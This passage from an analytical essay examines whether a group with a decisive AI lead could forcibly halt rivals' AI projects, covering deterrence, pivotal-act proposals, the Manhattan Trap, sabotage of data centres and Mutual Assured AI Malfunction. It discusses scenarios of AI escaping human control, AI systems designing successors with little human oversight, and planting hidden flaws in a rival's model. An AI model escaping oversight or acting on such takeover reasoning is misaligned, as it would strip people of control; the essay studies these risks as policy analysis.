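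An attacker might also try to kill the leaders who could order retaliation, or cut their links to the missiles. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses automated systems such as Dead Hand, a Soviet design meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack destroyed the command system. More states might adopt such systems if they feared an AI-assisted attack. Wider use would make a planned first strike less attractive but increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

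Deterrence also depends on the attacker's rulers caring about what they would lose. pimpale observes that dictators may not care about their citizens' lives. A small group with a well-stocked bunker and robots to do its work could be harder to deter than an elected government. But Stalin and Mao, who caused the deaths of millions of their own people, avoided nuclear war with the United States, perhaps because such a war would have threatened their rule.

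### Factories and slow armies

A weapon design only becomes useful once a country has built the weapon in large numbers and its army has learned to use it. The country with the best AI may not be the best at building weapons. In the opinion article *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that drone-making capacity and practical experience will matter alongside AI. He reports that a US plan from December 2025 aimed to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine expected to make 10 million drones in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers between 8 and 15 million.

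If the United States made 300,000 drones a year, it would need 33 years to build Amodei's ten million. But Ukraine is expected to make about five times as many drones in 2026 as it did in 2024, so a country under pressure can expand production quickly. AI might help design factories and run them with fewer workers, but getting the machine tools, power supply and materials would still take time.

Militaries are also slow to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared giving a military AI that it cannot absorb to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Ferguson blames similar problems for what he considers an American defeat in the 2026 war with Iran, though other strategic failures could explain that outcome.

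A group that had replaced most of its officers with AI might avoid some of this. It could change its plans overnight without persuading an admiral to give up his ships. But it would have lost people who knew how the old weapons worked and might have warned it about a bad plan.

### How long a lead lasts

All of this gives rivals time to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. A determined state could also steal a leading model or train its own. At the usual pace of progress, four months is far too short to design, build and deploy a system for hunting every Russian submarine. By the time the first prototypes were ready, Russia could be using AI as good as the AI that designed them.

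A four-month lead would matter much more if AI research suddenly became very fast. In Davidson's fast scenario, the nearest rival could go through the same acceleration four months later, but by then the leader might have hacked the rival or bought up chips. pimpale thinks a decisive lead is much less likely if the acceleration takes months or years, because several projects could go through it at the same time.

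Public releases can also understate the gap, since a group planning to dominate other states would have strong reason to withhold its best work. Rivals could then no longer learn from its products. However, Davidson and colleagues note that the number of organisations training models near the frontier grew from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. This growth makes it harder for one group to know that it is ahead of all the others.

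Other states may act before they know whether the lead is real. Patell and Guest warn that a government could start a preventive war because it feared American dominance, even if a decisive advantage turned out to be impossible. They suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by making commitments that it could not break without harming itself. Rulers who had just broken their own country's constitution would have trouble convincing rivals to believe such promises. Rivals might also sabotage the leading project while they still could.

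### The American atomic monopoly

America's atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical test of what a temporary technological lead allows.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States some protection and influence. It could shrink its army after the war and still promise to defend Western Europe against much larger Soviet forces. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Washington sent bombers to Britain as a warning. They were the same type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in 1949. It's hard to say how much the bomb influenced these decisions. It hadn't prevented the blockade or the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia a few months earlier, and it didn't make the Soviet army leave Eastern Europe.

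pimpale describes how several American hawks, including senior military officers, called for the United States to use its lead to fight a preventive war against the Soviet Union, before the Soviets could threaten it with nuclear weapons. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection that there were not enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets, but Eisenhower took office in 1953, so his objection can't explain why the United States didn't attack during its nuclear monopoly. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, a year after the first Soviet test.

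An attack might not have worked anyway. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It knew little about where Soviet scientists were working, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also overestimated how much time was left. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, almost four years after the first Soviet test actually took place.

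Spies helped the Soviet atomic programme catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed on details of its design, which the Soviet Union copied closely for its first test in August 1949. Soviet leaders also knew from Hiroshima that such a weapon would work, which made the enormous cost easier to justify.

A leading AI project could lose its secrets in the same way, and its success would encourage others to try. But AI differs from the early bomb in ways that might help the leader. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas the United States had to build its bombs one at a time. Satellites can find a large data centre more easily than American planes could find a secret Soviet laboratory in 1948. A small group that had already removed its country's generals and legislators might order the attack that Truman refused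 to consider. However, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until August 1949, while the group would face several countries that already have them.

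## The argument for halting everyone else's AI, and the objections

A group with a large lead in AI could have several reasons to stop its rivals' AI research, even if those rivals had nuclear weapons. It might want to protect its own position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) points out that forcing all other AI programmes to stop would make the leader's dominance permanent. The group might also want to deny its rivals a weapon, for instance because it feared that their AI could disarm its nuclear forces. Or it might believe that sufficiently advanced AI would endanger everyone, whoever built it.

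These motives can easily mix, since destroying one foreign data centre could serve them all. But the fear of dangerous AI has its own literature, and it could persuade people who don't want to rule anyone.

### AI nannies, AI police and pivotal acts

In 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, "with the explicit goal of keeping things on the planet under control" until people had worked out how to build a far more intelligent one safely. In his article *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the machine monitors the world through surveillance systems, blocks technologies that threaten its work and hands over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It also commands "a massive contingent of robots", but his examples are service robots and teachers, not soldiers. Goertzel thought that either the most powerful governments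 would have to cooperate or one party would have to install the machine without asking the others. He called the idea odious and wanted people to look for alternatives.

Alexey Turchin's 2018 version uses narrow AI, because a superhuman nanny might be impossible to control. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear power, most likely the United States or China, gains dominance, perhaps by finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and the codes to disable them. Then it sets up "AI police", which Turchin defines as an instrument "able to prevent the appearance of dangerous AI research anywhere on the globe". The police would identify everyone able to build superintelligence and monitor every suitable research centre. Turchin lists robot armies and drone swarms as ways to gain dominance, along with codebreaking and cyberweapons, but the police would rely mainly on surveillance. He doesn't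 recommend the plan, which he says could be dangerous and immoral.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) must carry out a "pivotal act". This is a single very large step that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI". AGI means AI that can do most of what people can, and an unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those its makers intended. Yudkowsky's usual example is using nanomachines to burn every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on, so it needs no armed robots. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

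The term "pivotal act" can also mean something much less aggressive. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines pivotal acts in its entry *Pivotal act* as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Making people far more intelligent would count, and it wouldn't require attacking a competitor. Arbital treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

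### Four premises

The case for a forced halt rests on four premises:

1. AI that escaped human control would be catastrophic.
2. If other projects continue, one of them will eventually build such an AI.
3. Governments won't agree to stop in time.
4. One group can stop everyone else at an acceptable cost.

Yudkowsky holds an extreme form of the first premise. He expects AI built with current methods to kill everyone, and would gladly accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Amadori and colleagues, however, describe a large group of experts who expect AI to take over much human work without ending civilisation or letting one country defeat all the rest. The first premise does not have to be certain to support a forced halt, but the danger from AI has to be greater than the dangers of the halt itself.

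Yudkowsky supports the second premise by arguing that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He expects five other projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The combined risk could be large even if each project were fairly careful. If each of five projects independently had a 20% chance of building an AI that escaped control, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.8⁵). But the group that wants to stop the others runs one of these five projects, which carries the same 20% risk.

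The third premise is a judgement about politics. Goertzel expected China and Russia to treat an American halt as an opportunity. A commenter on AI researcher Andrew Critch's post *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments haven't jointly banned that research, although everyone understands what a plague is and far less money is at stake than in AI. The comparison is a fair warning, but one failure doesn't show that every agreement would fail.

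The fourth premise has the most problems. Yudkowsky himself argues that no AI weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to stop everyone else. The group would therefore have to trust its own machine with the kind of power it feared in other people's machines. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object similarly to Goertzel's idea, arguing, according to the short reference entry *Nanny AI*, that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel finds this implausible because his machine would be only somewhat more intelligent than people and would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence.

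Turchin's narrow AI would avoid some of this difficulty but would be a weaker weapon. He expects any decisive advantage from it to last about a year at most, and says that using it would amount to starting a war against the whole world without overwhelming superiority.

The group would also have to keep the halt going. Another of Critch's readers objects that governments would treat anyone who destroyed the world's GPUs as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The group would then have to defeat every army and become a world government. A defender of pivotal acts concedes that destroying the GPUs once wouldn't be enough and suggests propaganda, or nanomachines that keep destroying new GPUs.

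Military robots could matter here, even though writing on AI nannies and pivotal acts gives them little or no role. A company that attacked its competitors could expect its own government to shut it down. Rulers with a loyal robot army would not have that problem, though they would still have to deal with foreign nuclear weapons.

Whether the risks of a forced halt are acceptable depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a halt removed three quarters of the danger from other projects, but carried a 10% risk of a catastrophic war and a 10% risk that the group's own AI would escape control. If the danger from other projects was 60%, the halt would reduce the total risk to about 31%. If it was 20%, the halt would raise the total to about 23%. These numbers are invented and leave out the harm of living under the group's rule, but they show why the same plan can look reasonable to someone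 as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and reckless to someone only moderately worried.

### Critch on planning a pivotal act

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it. He rejects the conclusion that the first project with safe AGI should shut down the rest by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held that view, and many others who joked about it. The shutdown methods he lists include hacking, threats, tiny robots that find and destroy AI hardware, and drones that burn out electronics with small electromagnetic charges. The drones are roughly the closest this literature comes to describing a robot army.

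Critch's main objection is that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Some later move to other companies and take knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they take more risks to finish first. Inside the company, a new employee who questions the plan can look like a traitor. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

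He thinks humanity should have tools for destroying AI hardware in emergencies, such as when an AI has spread across the internet, but that AI companies should not build them. A company could instead demonstrate alarming new abilities to influential outsiders before it reached AGI, and they could help regulate the technology.

The reader who raised gain-of-function research replied that these problems don't settle the matter. He believes one group acting alone is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than governments acting together, even after allowing for how competitors would react. Critch answered that the reader was still judging the act without considering the years of fear and panic leading up to it. Neither gave a calculation to support his view.

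In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many institutions could reach the same result through many smaller acts. According to one reader's summary of the debate, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would also require steps that are politically unthinkable today.

In 2022 Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to support pivotal acts. A milder version of the idea has since become more prominent. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to offer China a deal once an American victory in the race is certain. China would accept a ban on the spread of superintelligence in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept because it would have no other option, so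 the agreement would depend on an American lead, as a forced halt would.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that trying to get such a lead would be self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate the race, also make it extremely dangerous.

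Rivals would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, because afterwards their nuclear weapons might no longer protect them. The leading state could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but such large data centres would probably be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but the race would then be too close to leave anyone time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players didn't face the consequences of a real war.

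A race would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. Only very rapid progress is likely to give one state a decisive advantage over others that are also developing AI, and rapid progress leaves little time to test methods of control. If those methods failed, the state would lose control of a machine able to defeat every army, including its own.

Even if the state avoided war and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman say this would make a successful coup far more likely, and that an AI race pursued in the name of democracy could therefore end democracy.

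This is a strong argument against starting a race, at least for a democracy. It is less likely to deter people who would benefit from a coup, since they want the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about. A group that already had a decisive lead would also have survived the most dangerous part of the race, so it would need other reasons not to use that lead.

Katzke and Futerman believe that states can escape the race because it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if each pair of numbers lists the column player's points first.) If the rival holds back with probability *q*, a state expects 10*q* points from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*,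 from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth (about 11%), so even poor inspections could provide enough trust.

The result depends on how much a state values winning alone. If winning were worth 9 points instead of 2, the state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before it was better off holding back too. If winning were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, and 2 may be a reasonable value for such states. Rulers who wanted to dominate the world might choose a number closer to 12.

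Even a state that only wants to survive may endanger everyone else. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds its own. If China's project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, the risk of extinction without the American project would be only 2% (0.2 × 0.1). The American project would then make extinction five times as likely, even though the United States could sincerely describe its decision as self-defence.

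### Telling protection from ambition

A group that halted everyone else's AI research to stay in power would probably claim to be preventing a catastrophe. Outsiders would learn more about its sincerity from whether it let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, accepted the limits it imposed on others and gave up its special powers on a fixed date than from whether it kept its own AI running. Keeping its AI wouldn't disprove the claim, because a sincere group would also need AI to enforce the halt.

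Even with a fixed end date, the halt may not end on time. Goertzel sets a 200-year term for his AI nanny, but suggests restarting it for another couple of centuries if nobody has solved the remaining problems by then. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, his later journal article, also considers a nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

Goertzel considers the worry that the builders might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. He replies that they would be afraid to, because other people might capture and torture them to get the password. Builders guarded by a robot army wouldn't have that fear. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project, which would be a better safeguard. But countries that could cooperate on building a nanny might also be able to agree on a halt, and the case for using force assumes that they can't.

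Turchin thinks an attempt at world domination is more likely to serve national or sectarian goals than to prevent dangerous AI, and he warns that corrupt officials could misuse the system for profit. But he expects the winners to restrict other AI projects, because they would have learned from their own victory how powerful AI was. Even a selfish group might therefore prevent some dangerous research. There is also a risk that a group sincerely trying to prevent dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe by trusting its own AI too much.

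### Slowing down by agreement

Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty that covers only projects to build superintelligence. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a state won't let them in if they could also learn its military secrets. AI in general is a bad candidate for a treaty, because armies and ordinary businesses use similar systems. A superintelligence project should be easier to recognise, since it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further checks.

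They acknowledge that this would get harder if developers could split training between many sites or needed much less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. This would weaken a forced halt as well as a treaty. Yudkowsky similarly thinks agreements between powerful states can only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

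An agreement might also involve force. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 TIME article in which Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium and said countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Unlike a pivotal act by one company, such a strike would enforce a rule that many states had accepted, though the country that owned the data centre might not be one of them. Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict might be enough to keep rational states from cheating.

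The proposals of 2026 were milder. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei took up the idea of pacing in September. His proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies could create some of the trust that Katzke and Futerman consider necessary, but only if Chinese officials believed what the evaluators reported. His aim of keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible would make that harder, because China would fear that lead.

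The AI dialogue between the United States and China could help each government find out whether the other is racing. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it wanted AI capable of world domination, and the evidence suggested it was more interested in particular uses of AI. He warns that an American project to build such AI could start the race it was meant to win. Talks might prevent that mistake, but they don't by themselves limit what either country builds.

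## Stopping AI projects by sabotage, attack and occupation

A group that couldn't get an agreement, or didn't want one, would have to stop foreign AI projects by force. It could hack them, bomb their data centres, seize the factories that make their chips, threaten their researchers, or occupy the country and inspect it. Governments have used most of these methods against nuclear programmes, and in 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all hit commercial data centres during wars. No state is publicly known to have attacked another country's laboratories to keep it from building superintelligence.

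The recovery times below are rough estimates, based mostly on those nuclear and wartime cases.

| Method | What it destroys | Time to recover | Can the attacker hide it? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Data, training runs, sometimes machinery | Hours to about two years | Often, for a while | Hacking in return |
| Strikes on data centres and power | Buildings, cooling, some chips | Months to years | Rarely | Similar strikes, possibly war |
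| Seizing chip factories | The supply of new chips | Years | No | War with the owner and its allies |
| Threats and killings | Know-how, willingness to work | Depends on who is left | Killings sometimes, ultimatums no | Killings in return, secret programmes |
| Occupation with inspections | Whole programmes, while the occupiers stay | Years after they leave | No | Armed resistance, or nuclear war |

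### Hacking

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted it. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, which is consistent with the 11% given in *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on whether states could deter each other by sabotaging AI projects.

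Officials in the Obama administration estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the attack had little lasting effect, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iran for a series of attacks on the websites of US banks, which may have been retaliation.

An AI project would probably recover faster than Natanz did. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model as they go. If they save one every six hours, an attack that wipes the current version sets them back at most six hours of training, plus the time they need to clean the system. A subtler attack that nobody notices for a month could set them back a month. Software that destroyed the chips would do more harm, but the MIRI essay notes that it would have to work on different equipment run by different companies, and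 that operators could switch off the power once machines started to fail.

Sabotage might do more damage by making a country distrust its own AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim that it had, and that the United States might then be afraid to use the model for sensitive work. A group whose army consisted of robots would have even more to fear from such a claim.

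In the Ukraine war, hackers have already attacked data centres in at least two operations where robots would have been no help. *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025) describes an attack in January 2024 that disrupted Ukraine's state railway, its postal service and an energy company. That April, Ukraine reportedly wiped more than 300 terabytes from a data centre that served Russia's arms industry.

### Bombing nuclear sites

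On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Iraq was at war with Iran and didn't strike back. Israeli leaders said they had stopped Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb in the 1980s. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the raid pushed Iraq into a secret programme with far more staff and money, which may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

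In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. American bombers then hit three sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

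These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding a plant under a mountain takes years, but a few surviving centrifuges and a stock of enriched uranium could be enough for a small secret effort. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. It also suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about the programme after the attack than before. By February 2026 the United States was bombing Iran again.

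A large data centre is a much easier target than Fordow, but a government that expects an attack can move chips to another site, just as it can move uranium.

### Data centres hit in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones so that the region can keep running if one fails. The Emirates region lost two of its three zones, and several banks and payment firms had outages. Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS did work for the US military there. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers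 highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that spread worldwide.

The damage lasted much longer than the outages. *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reported during a truce that repairs would take several months. In September, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS could not recover data in Bahrain or in one of its zones in the Emirates, and was still replacing equipment. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, so an attacker who wanted to stop their work would have had to hit those regions too.

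A Russian attack destroyed a data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in Kyiv on 23 September. Chris Stokel-Walker reports in *Scientific American* that only about one customer in 20 lost service, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

The attacks most relevant to AI came in October. Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir on 8, 9 and 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites held Yandex's three supercomputers, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. On 14 October drones hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, says this site was due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027. Ukraine said it was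 responding to Russian attacks on its own data centres. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* points out that the Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a factory that supplies the arms industry, so Ukraine may not have been aiming at AI every time.

Accounts of the damage conflict. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips to take years, because sanctions make such chips hard for Russia to buy. On 26 October Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Neither account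 is very reliable, because the specialists were judging from outside within a week of the first strike and Yandex had customers to reassure. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex later admitted permanently losing 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud, partly because of "critical damage to equipment".

If Yandex is right, it got its most valuable computers out within 18 days of the first strike, although they were not yet running again. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) adds that the machines don't depend on each other and could go to different places. A few nights of drone attacks may still have set Russia back by years, according to the specialists. That estimate depends on the sanctions, because an American company that lost the same chips could replace them much more easily.

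Attacking the power supply would affect more sites at once, and some equipment, such as large transformers, can take years to replace. But a blackout would also affect homes and hospitals, so it would provoke more anger than a fire in a server hall. Such an attack could also be dangerous, since Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo draws its electricity from a nearby nuclear power station.

### Chip factories, researchers and ultimatums

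A state that loses a data centre can build another if it can still get chips. Seizing the chip factories would close off that option for many countries at once, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A new factory takes several years to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025).

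An invader might not be able to run the chip factories it captured. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. A group that only wanted to stop AI research in other countries might accept this if it had enough factories at home.

Chips that countries already owned would keep working, and researchers would learn to use them more efficiently. Davidson and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. The group would still have to find the existing data centres.

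Killing researchers has a poor record of ending programmes. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons, reportedly with a machine gun fired by remote control from another country. Iran's parliament responded within days with a law ordering higher uranium enrichment, which began in January 2021. AI research may be even harder to stop this way, because thousands of people know how to do it and have published much of what they know. If AI systems took over the research, a project would depend less on its human researchers. Robots would make such killings easier, because nobody would have to go near the victim or escape afterwards.

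The group could also threaten a government, hoping not to have to attack. This works only if the government believes that the group will attack if it refuses and leave it alone if it agrees. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain. Eight years later, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons.

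### Occupation and inspection

The most complete bans on research followed total defeat in war. In November 1945, American troops in Japan cut up the country's cyclotrons, machines used in nuclear physics, and dumped some of them into Tokyo Bay. In Germany, the Allies banned applied nuclear physics in 1946. The bans held until the occupiers lifted them, which in West Germany happened in 1955. But both countries had surrendered, neither had nuclear weapons, and the occupiers kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers there.

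Inspectors can sometimes shut down a weapons programme without an occupation. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors found and dismantled the secret nuclear programme it had developed after the Osirak raid. Sanctions and the threat of air strikes backed them up. The inspectors left in 1998, and when the United States invaded in 2003, it found that Iraq had not rebuilt the programme. About 4,500 American soldiers died in the occupation that followed.

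Robots could matter much more in occupation than in sabotage, because occupation needs so many people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 troops per 1,000 residents as a common minimum. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would mean 28 million troops. If robots did nine tenths of the work, the occupier would still need 2.8 million people, but it would lose far fewer. Heavy losses have often pushed governments to end occupations, so a robot army might stay much longer.

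A group that cared only about AI could leave most of the population alone and guard the places where large numbers of chips were running. If there were 1,000 such sites and each needed 100 guards, the group would need 100,000 people or robots. Guarding a fence is closer to what ground robots can do today than searching homes is, but the group would still need to carry out searches to find hidden sites.

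Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing, since a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that serves a bank. Software that could read millions of records would help them more than armed robots would. The group could not send inspectors or robots into a country with nuclear weapons without first dealing with the threat of retaliation.

### The chance of finding every project

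Suppose there are ten AI projects in the world and the group has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), as with the ten missile launchers. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, it would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each one.

The group may also fail to stop a project it has found. If it stops only 90% of the projects it finds, its chance of stopping any given project falls to 85.5%, and its chance of stopping all ten falls to 21%.

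Past experience suggests that 95% may be too high for hidden programmes. According to the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. AI data centres are harder to hide, because they are huge and give off a lot of heat. But a few well-hidden projects can greatly reduce the chance of finding them all. If the group has a 99% chance of finding each of eight projects and a 50% chance of finding each of the other two, its chance of finding all ten is 23%. Even if it were certain to find the first eight, that chance would rise only to 25%.

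Spreading a project over several sites makes it easier to discover and harder to destroy. If the group has an independent 80% chance of finding each of five sites, it will almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%), but it has only a 33% chance of finding all five (0.8⁵). The project might continue more slowly at the remaining sites if its developers could train a model over long-distance links. But records or prisoners from one site might lead the group to the rest.

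An occupier could also keep searching. If a second search had a 95% chance of finding each project the first had missed, the chance of finding all ten would rise to about 98%. This assumes the first search missed projects only by chance. A second search would probably also miss a project hidden under a mountain, and new projects could start between searches.

Models that people have already downloaded are nearly impossible to get back. If 10,000 copies of an open-weight model existed and the group found 95% of them, 500 would be left, and anyone who had one could make more. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best models overall, so a forced halt in 2026 would have left the rest of the world with AI almost as good as the leader's. The halt could still prevent other countries from training much stronger models, as long as training required data centres large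 enough to find.

### Attacks on the group itself

The group's own data centres would be as large and immobile as everyone else's. Its opponents would have an easier job because they would need to cripple only one project, while the group would have to find every other project in the world. If five states each had an independent 50% chance of crippling the group's project, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.5⁵).

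Attackers wouldn't need advanced AI of their own to damage an AI project. Ukraine used drones to hit data centres belonging to Russia, a nuclear power, and Iran used them to hit an American company's. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading American project, because Russia has little hope of catching up. If very few people controlled the most capable AI, killing them might do more harm to the project than bombing it.

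Robots could guard the group's data centres, and the group could bury or scatter its chips. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are large, fixed and expensive, and therefore hard to defend and replace. After the Iranian attacks, the Emirates began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

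### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some researchers hope that this vulnerability could keep the peace, an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Suppose the United States hands its AI research to thousands of AI systems, which design their own successors with hardly any human oversight. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion". China would fear that the Americans will either keep control of the resulting AI and use it to dominate China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. China would have no reason to trust American promises about the AI, because the AI could make those promises unenforceable.

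So China interferes, first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and then with strikes on data centres. It may finally attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. The United States has a chance to back down at each stage. If American leaders foresee this, they won't start the recursion. The threat of American sabotage restrains China in the same way.

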